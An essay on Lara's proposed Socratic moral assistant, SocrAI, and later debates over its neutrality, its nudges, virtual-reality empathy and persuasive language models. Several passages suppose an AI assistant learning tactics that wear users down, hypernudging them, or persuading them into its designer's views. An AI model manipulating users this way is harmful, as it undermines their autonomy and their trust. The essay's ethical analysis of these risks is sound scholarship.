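Marta wants her town to take an old man's field against his wishes and build a clinic on it, because it would make people happier overall. But she also thinks the clinic's doctors must never lie to patients, even if a lie would make everyone happier, because patients deserve respect. The assistant asks why happiness settles the first question but not the second. Marta replies that lying to people treats them as tools. The assistant asks whether taking a man's land does the same. Marta suggests that respect comes first, and that happiness only decides between options that respect everyone.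 The assistant then asks whether she still wants the field. She might give it up or argue that a public vote and a fair price would show the owner enough respect, and the assistant does not tell her which answer is right.

Marta's new rule is what Lara and Deckers call a "meta-criterion", a principle that makes her other reasons coherent, and they want the assistant to ask for one. But some philosophers, such as W. D. Ross, think there are several basic moral duties and no master principle for ranking them. On that view, Marta could keep both of her original judgements by weighing each case separately. An assistant that kept asking for a meta-criterion would push her towards one kind of moral theory, although Lara and Deckers say it should not commit users to any.

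### From Socratic assistant to SocrAI

Lara named the assistant SocrAI in his 2021 paper and described its design in more detail. It would be a conversational program with no robot body. Lara classes it as an artificial moral agent. It would judge for itself whether the user's answers met the standards of good reasoning and adapt its next questions accordingly. It would not need consciousness or free will. On a scale devised by the philosopher James Moor, SocrAI would be an "explicit ethical agent", which applies general ethical principles to particular situations and ranks one level below a full ethical agent.

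This is hard to reconcile with the mussels example. Lara and Deckers had argued that computers cannot make moral judgements, but Lara now has SocrAI making "ethical judgements" about users' answers. He could reply that assessing someone's reasoning is more mechanical than deciding what is right. That is partly true, since a program can spot a contradiction without caring about anyone. But a good questioner also has to notice what the user has missed, such as the strangeness of the animals on Geoff's beach, and Lara and Deckers thought this required emotional sensitivity.

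Lara proposes a hybrid design. Programmers would build in rules of good reasoning, and the assistant would learn from experience how to apply them and how to talk to people. Moral principles programmed into a machine often conflict, but Lara expects far fewer conflicts between rules of reasoning, such as those for logic and conceptual precision. His main technical models were IBM's Project Debater, which searched legal and academic databases for arguments, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. He says developers would have to redirect these systems' persuasive abilities towards teaching.

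He sees little danger in letting SocrAI learn its own methods, because its only goal would be to get a better argument out of the user. It might learn that following a vague argument to its conclusion works better than pointing out the vague term. That example is harmless, but an assistant that learned which tactics make people revise their views could also learn to wear them down.

Users might not enjoy the questioning even if it went well. Lara notes that in one of Plato's dialogues Euthyphro cuts the conversation short because he is in a hurry. Lara hopes people would react better to SocrAI, since it has no doctrine to teach, but he accepts that only those who share Socrates' belief in an examined life would be willing to take part. He had raised a similar problem with oxytocin, which he thought selfish people would not volunteer to take. SocrAI may likewise attract people who are already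 reflective and miss many who most need questioning.

### How neutral would it be?

Lara's ideal is procedural neutrality, which means holding users to standards of good reasoning without steering them towards particular moral values. He takes the idea partly from work by Owen Schaefer and Savulescu. He argues that if designers built their values into the assistant, the values users ended up with would not really be their own.

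One worry is that nobody could then say whether a user had improved, and that SocrAI might just train people to argue cleverly for anything, like the sophists Socrates opposed. Lara replies that requiring consistency, precision and respect for facts would rule out many widely accepted moral positions. Several incompatible positions would remain, which he welcomes because people who see more defensible options can choose more autonomously.

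Lara also adds a seventh function, cognitive empathy, which is the ability to understand how someone else thinks and feels without necessarily wanting to help them. Users could use a virtual reality headset to experience a situation from another person's position. Avatars would represent roles rather than particular personalities, to reduce bias. Lara avoids compassionate empathy because it would steer users towards caring about other people's welfare, which is a substantive moral value.

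But he defends cognitive empathy by saying that morality requires equal consideration of everyone's beliefs and interests. Utilitarians would agree, though people who put their family or friends first might not, and Lara spent years trying to accommodate their loyalties. In a footnote, he also wants SocrAI to learn from the Stoics how to show users that some mistakes come from an "excessively materialistic and self-centred outlook". That is a fairly substantive moral criticism. SocrAI would be more neutral than a machine built on a single ethical theory, but less neutral than Lara suggests.

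### SocrAI or a human Socrates?

A human teacher could use the same method, so Lara asks why anyone would need SocrAI. He compares it with a trained instructor who has access to the same databases. The first three rows of the table make up what he calls teaching skills.

| Point of comparison | Lara's preference | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Handling information | SocrAI | It works faster, does not tire and can monitor the user's condition |
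| Conversation | The human, as of 2021 | Software was slow and missed nuances |
| Availability | SocrAI, once it is affordable | It has no working hours and can use many languages |
| Neutrality | SocrAI, with precautions | It lacks the biased emotions that evolution gave humans |
| Motivation | SocrAI | Users would find it more reliable, and virtual reality would make other people's situations vivid |

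To keep SocrAI neutral, Lara would give it no human or animal form, because people become attached to robots that look like pets or people. He also rules out "affective computing", in which machines imitate users' emotions and attitudes. In their joint article, he and Deckers had welcomed emotional appeal as a way to build trust, and suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled theirs and its language suited their emotional state. But by 2021 Lara thought such techniques could make users too dependent, or help a malicious designer to manipulate them. He accepts that some people might find a cold assistant off-putting, but expects them to get used to it, and thinks shy or irritable people might even prefer it to a human teacher.

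The change fits Lara's concern with autonomy, but it weakens his answer to the question of motivation. AI cannot correct selfishness or a weak will directly, so both papers argue that good arguments can change people's feelings indirectly, and that conclusions people reach on their own move them more. Lara and Deckers had also counted on emotional appeal to increase trust. Without it, Lara relies more on SocrAI's reputation for reliability, and would let users pause at any point to ask where its information came from.

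Lara and Deckers criticised auxiliary advisers partly because people would defer to a machine they thought reliable, but Lara now counts perceived reliability as an advantage of SocrAI. A user who trusts it that much may hear "Why do you think this is the best reason?" as a hint to give a different one. The evidence he cites on trust in machines is also indirect. One of his main sources is about automated cars and medical diagnosis systems, neither of which involves arguing with someone about their values.

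### The 2023 collection

Lara and Deckers worked together again to edit *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which has a 2023 copyright date but came out in January 2024. They divided the book into three parts, on whether AI systems can be ethical, disputes over particular uses, and the limits AI needs. In *Review of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Intropi (2026) says that most of the contributors work at Spanish universities. Intropi recommends the book as an introduction to the field but is surprised that it has no chapter on AI and jobs.

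Lara, Joan Llorca Albareda and Paloma García Díaz wrote the chapter on the moral status of AI, which covers the dispute behind the mussels example. They consider whether AI systems could be moral agents, bear responsibility or have rights. In another chapter, Juan Ignacio del Valle, Llorca Albareda and Rueda ask whether virtual assistants will make people dependent on them. Robert Anthony Gamboa Dennis, reviewing *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says these three seem to prefer the Socratic assistant to other proposals for moral improvement. Their preference is not independent support, because Rueda had worked on Lara's projects for years.

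## How has Lara developed the idea since, and what do critics say?

The SocrAI of 2021 would question its users and leave the rest to them. In *Socratic nudges, virtual moral assistants and the problem of autonomy*, Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López (2024) concluded that it could also nudge them without manipulating them. This is surprising, because in 2021 Lara had treated much of this kind of influence as a threat to autonomy.

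### When does a nudge manipulate?

A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option, without forbidding the others or changing the incentives much. For example, a cafeteria can put fruit where customers see it first, or an employer can enrol staff in a pension plan unless they opt out. These nudges work because people make many decisions quickly, using rules of thumb.

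In 2021 Lara objected to nudges that exploit mental shortcuts to steer people towards a particular moral view. He argued that they bypass people's reasoning, so people accept the designer's aims blindly. AI would make this worse through "hypernudging", in which software learns from people's past behaviour and keeps rearranging the choices they see. Lara thought hypernudges could not be transparent because their algorithms are so hard to understand. He made an exception for nudges that encourage people to reflect.

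Lara and his co-author drop both arguments in the 2024 article. They now say that someone who always takes the nearest food is just as autonomous whether the fruit is nearest by chance or because a manager put it there. They also answer the worry about opacity, saying that users need to understand what a nudge is for but not the code behind it. For example, users can understand why a health app shows a sad face after they eat too many carbohydrates.

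They worry about manipulation instead, and a nudge has to pass three tests to be free of it:

- **Aims:** it does not impose values or interests that are alien to the person.
- **Transparency:** an attentive person could work out, without much effort, what the nudge is for and how it works.
- **Resistance:** the person can notice the pressure in time and easily resist it.

The transparency test is deliberately weak, because many nudges would stop working if people were told about them. But it is stricter than the standard that Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudges, set for governments, which is that they must be willing to defend a nudge in public. A government could meet that standard while using subliminal advertising to promote toothbrushing, and citizens would still be unable to check what else it was advertising.

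The first test rules out some rival designs. Jason Borenstein and Ronald Arkin suggested companion robots that smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when they refuse, to bring the children closer to John Rawls's principles of justice. Michał Klincewicz preferred robots that teach Stoic habits, such as imagining the loss of things one values. In 2021 Lara thought Klincewicz's nudges might even improve autonomy. Now he and Rodríguez-López object that Stoicism is one particular view of the good life, and that calmer people do not necessarily make better moral decisions.

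SocrAI is supposed to have no moral view of its own to promote, so it passes this test almost by definition. The defence of Socratic nudges therefore depends on SocrAI being neutral. If its requirement to consider everyone's interests equally is already a moral view, its nudges promote that view.

### Which nudges may SocrAI use?

Lara Sánchez and Rodríguez-López consider nudges that would help people think and others that would help them act on their conclusions.

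| Nudge | Purpose | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing the credibility of a source | To open users to evidence against their views | Acceptable |
| Pointing out a clash with the user's earlier statements | To make stubborn users reconsider | Acceptable |
| A traffic light for tiredness, noise and so on | To warn users that it is a bad time to decide | Acceptable |
| Wording questions so that users lean towards doubt | To make users less sure of themselves | Manipulative |
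| Reminding users of their past commitments | To overcome procrastination | Depends on the user |
| Praising progress, or comparing users with others | To build confidence | Depends on the user |
| Virtual reality that arouses strong compassion | To motivate users to help | Manipulative |
| Virtual reality that shows another point of view | To make users more impartial | Acceptable |

They judge hidden wording most strictly. SocrAI tries to encourage doubt, but users would notice wording that prompts it only after they had answered, too late to take the argument in another direction. The article compares this with road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they brake before they know why. Earlier, however, the article lists such markings among the nudges that encourage reflection and respect autonomy. The later judgement fits the resistance test better.

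The nudges they accept also have problems. Pointing out a contradiction works partly because people like to appear consistent. But a user can restore consistency by returning to the older view, even if the newer one was better.

Nudges that motivate people are harder to justify. SocrAI's constant questioning might discourage some users, so the assistant would tell them how much they had improved. It could also tell them when they were doing better than other people, using data from social networks or similar assistants. One precedent is a successful letter from the UK tax office, which told suspected tax avoiders that most other citizens had paid on time.

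Lara and his co-author admit that they cannot say in general whether people could easily resist such messages, because some care much more than others about being consistent or outdoing their peers. They suggest studying each user's psychology first and adjusting the nudges to fit, which looks a lot like the hypernudging that worried Lara in 2021. The comparisons are also strange for a Socratic assistant, because Lara and his co-author list deference to the majority among the biases SocrAI should correct, then propose exploiting what they call the motivational version of the same bias. SocrAI would also pass on only the favourable comparisons, so a user who realised this would have little reason to believe them.

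### Virtual reality and other people's shoes

The two verdicts on virtual reality go back to Lara's work with Jon Rueda. *Virtual Reality and Empathy Enhancement* (Rueda and Lara, 2020) examined the film-maker Chris Milk's claim, made in a 2015 talk, that virtual reality is "the ultimate empathy machine". Milk had co-created *Clouds Over Sidra*, a 360-degree film about a 12-year-old Syrian girl in a refugee camp in Jordan.

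Rueda and Lara doubted that such films would make people more empathetic. In most of the experiments they reviewed, people who watched in a headset felt little or no more empathy than people who watched on an ordinary screen. They also worried that strong emotions lead us to favour people who are close to us or look like us, and that a biased film could exploit those emotions without giving viewers any reasons for its view.

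They saw more promise in embodiment, in which the user sees a virtual body in place of their own, moving as they move. The experiments they describe had mixed but interesting results:

- Men who had committed domestic abuse experienced verbal abuse from inside a woman's virtual body. Afterwards they were better at recognising emotions in faces.
- People who had embodied a colour-blind avatar spent twice as long helping colour-blind people as those who had only imagined the condition.
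- Light-skinned participants who embodied dark-skinned avatars showed less implicit racial bias, and in one experiment the effect lasted at least a week. But when another team set the scene in a job interview, bias increased.
- Over eight weeks, people who had embodied a homeless person had more positive attitudes towards homeless people than those who did less immersive exercises. They did not feel more empathy than people who had done a traditional perspective-taking exercise.

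The last result suggests that embodiment can change attitudes without increasing empathy. Rueda and Lara acknowledge this and discuss a rival explanation, that people come to associate themselves with the avatar's body. They call the approach "humbly promising" and say that reason should guide it. They think designers should help users empathise with groups they find difficult when there are good moral reasons, and only in suitable situations. For instance, a judge about to sentence someone should not get extra help empathising with the accused.

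In 2021 Erick Ramirez, Miles Elliott and Per-Erik Milam argued that using virtual reality to nudge people towards empathy is often unethical, because it deceives them into thinking they have experienced what it is like to be someone else. They say other people's reactions depend on memories and character traits that a headset cannot supply. They would prefer simulations that make the user a witness and encourage sympathy instead.

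Lara and Rueda (2021), in *Virtual Reality Not for “Being Someone” but for “Being in Someone Else's Shoes”*, replied that this confuses imagining being another person, with that person's thoughts and feelings, with imagining how you yourself would feel in their situation. Someone who tries to get up a flight of steps in a virtual wheelchair can learn something about that obstacle without learning what life is like for any particular wheelchair user. Lara and Rueda would explain this limit to participants beforehand and use only simple, typical situations.

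This is a good answer to the charge of deception. Lara and Rueda also admit that people who imagine themselves in someone else's place tend to overestimate how similar the other person is to them. They think designers could correct for this by supplying information the user lacks.

They also argue that embodiment works better than witnessing, partly because it is very likely to produce compassion and a willingness to help. This is hard to reconcile with Lara's position two months earlier, when he wanted SocrAI to avoid compassion so that it would stay neutral. By 2024 he counted compassionate virtual reality as manipulative. Embodiment that reliably makes people compassionate is not the neutral tool he wanted, but without that effect it loses much of its power to motivate them.

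Choosing whose perspective users can experience is also a moral decision. Researchers have already put people in the bodies of virtual cattle. A designer who offers the cow's perspective but never the farmer's takes a side on eating meat, even if the assistant never mentions it. Lara, who has argued for decades that animals matter morally, might think it is the right side.

### Autonomy beyond the assistant

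Lara's other recent work on AI extends his interest in autonomy to systems that already influence people. In *AI‑powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, Del Valle and Lara (2023) argue that developers have improved recommender systems without thinking enough about their effects on users. They use value sensitive design, a method for identifying the values a technology affects and taking them into account when building it. They divide autonomy into competence, which is roughly the ability to decide well, and authenticity, which is roughly deciding by one's own values. They turn these into a hierarchy of requirements and apply it to an imaginary recommender system.

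This approach is useful because a recommender can satisfy people and still fail them in both respects. A video site might predict perfectly what someone will watch next while making it harder for them to stop and ask whether they want to watch anything.

Lara wrote the 2023 chapter on moral status with García Díaz and Joan Llorca Albareda, who was the first author. They begin by observing that machines can now act and decide rationally, which challenges theories of moral status designed for living beings. They then ask whether AI systems have, or could have, the properties that would make them matter morally. The chapter surveys the debates and is less personal than Lara's papers on SocrAI.

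*Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics*, published in the journal *Patterns* in 2025, has thirteen authors. Rueda is listed first, and the others include Lara and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology. According to the summary on PhilPeople, they argue that dignity has many philosophical interpretations, and that using the word vaguely and uncritically can be counterproductive for AI ethics. The argument fits Lara's habit of testing ideas that others take for granted, though with so many co-authors it is hard to know how much of it is his own.

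"Autonomy" is open to the same complaint, and AutAI is partly an attempt to answer it. On the project's website, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Autonomy*, the University of Granada team says that debates about AI use ambiguous concepts. Too many authors, in its view, either list good and bad consequences or draw ethical conclusions from one system. The team plans to combine the strengths of rival theories of autonomy into an "eclectic" conception. It would use that conception to derive criteria for judging technologies, then ethical principles for designing and using them, and finally proposals for applying those principles.

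The dignity paper is the most recent publication on the project's list. Judging by the titles, the list does not yet include the combined theory or the ethical principles. Some of the project's work is closer to Lara's older concerns. At its 2024 seminar, he spoke about personal autonomy and opaque algorithmic decisions, Rodríguez-López about virtual reality and autonomy, and García Díaz about robot teachers.

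### Inspiration or authority?

Outside Granada, the most detailed support for the Socratic assistant comes from Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*. They distinguish two ways of learning from someone, deference and inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she learns by deference. If he points to the window and she sees the rain for herself, she learns by inspiration.

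Deference works well for history or physics, where few people can check everything themselves. They think that in ethics it leaves people with correct opinions they don't understand. Someone who knows that stealing from a friend is wrong, but not why, may not know what to think about an unfamiliar kind of theft. They therefore reject advisers that simply announce the right answer, and they endorse Lara and Deckers's alternative because it questions people instead.

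But asking questions is not enough. Landes and colleagues note that a pointed question, such as whether a diner is sure they want steak instead of vegan pizza, can work as an instruction. Users need to treat the machine's output as something to think about, taking it seriously enough to make an effort but not so seriously that they just agree.

This is a problem for Lara, who expected SocrAI's reputation for reliability to make its arguments more motivating. He could reply that users can pause at any time to ask where its information comes from and always make the final decision. He could also say that deferring to it on facts is harmless. That is often true, but the assistant would supply facts and question values in the same conversation, and users may not distinguish the two. Landes and colleagues mention people who have used language models to write legal briefs and filed them without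 checking their accuracy.

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, Giubilini, Porsdam Mann, Voinea and colleagues (2024) propose another way to use AI to prompt reflection. They adopt Lara and Deckers's three categories, but stress that people's values keep changing and that people often don't recognise them. Their proposal, iSAGE, is a language model trained on a person's own moral views and past decisions to help them see what they value. Landes and colleagues endorse iSAGE alongside the Socratic assistant, but their endorsement isn't independent, since Cristina Voinea worked on both papers. iSAGE might be a useful addition because a Socratic assistant can only test the views that users bring to it, but iSAGE would need a great deal of personal data.

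Richard Volkman and Katleen Gabriels raised a different objection in 2023, doubting that a single assistant was enough. They proposed several AI interlocutors, each arguing from a different moral tradition. Lara already wants SocrAI to show users as many defensible positions as possible, but users can dismiss a neutral summary of Buddhist ethics more easily than a Buddhist interlocutor that argues back. Using several openly partisan interlocutors might also be more honest than presenting one as value-free, as long as users took more than one of them seriously.

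Rueda gave another reason to doubt that SocrAI could be neutral in his 2023 interview with Nautilus. He said that AI systems have biases very similar to ours and could amplify them, whereas Lara had argued that machines lack the biased emotions that evolution gave humans. Rueda was optimistic about the Socratic assistant overall, but he worried about users' data and about people losing moral skills by relying on it. He would be more cautious about giving it to children, who are still developing their autonomy.

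*Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* addresses the worry that technology might make moral improvement too easy to be worth much. It treats the Socratic assistant as an aid that still leaves users plenty of work to do. This seems right, since it is hard to have your views challenged repeatedly.

In *From moral bio-enhancement to AI for moral enhancement*, Neira Castro (2024) supports SocrAI for a more ambitious purpose. He thinks biomedical enhancement is a poor way to reduce global risks because it can create problems similar to those it is meant to solve. He considers SocrAI less risky, but proposes three criteria for assessing and improving its safety and effectiveness. He also says anyone proposing moral enhancement should consider political, economic and social institutions, and argues that SocrAI could affect them.

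Although Neira Castro belongs to the AutAI team, his point about institutions is an important qualification. Lara first turned to moral enhancement because of problems like famine and climate change, and even a person who reasons perfectly about the climate is constrained by their energy system and government.

### What language models have changed

In 2021 Lara still preferred a human teacher for conversation, and said that only time would tell whether machines could catch up. Large language models have since become fluent enough that conversational ability is no longer an obstacle. Anyone can now have a general-purpose chatbot question their moral views, in many languages and at any hour.

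This makes SocrAI much easier to build but doesn't create demand for it. Landes and colleagues point out that companies usually design assistants to make life simpler, whereas this one would make decisions harder. The firms that had contacted Lara by early 2023 would have faced the same problem. If users can tell a chatbot to stop arguing and just give an answer, they will probably do so quite often.

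Fluency also makes the worry about autonomy more serious. Language models can persuade people in conversation, and an assistant that is good at questioning users could also be good at getting them to adopt its designer's views.

Persuasive AI raises another difficulty for Lara, who had assumed that an assistant could motivate people only indirectly, by helping them reach conclusions they felt were their own. A sufficiently persuasive AI might talk people into giving to charity without teaching them anything. This would tempt a consequentialist, because the money would do good whether or not the donors reasoned well. Lara would probably answer that a system able to talk people into giving could talk them into almost anything else, and that only people who can reason for themselves have much protection against it.

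Whether SocrAI would give them that protection is an empirical question. People who argue well with an assistant's help may have learnt to reason, or may just be following good prompts. To tell the difference, researchers would have to take the assistant away and see how those people handled a new moral problem months later.
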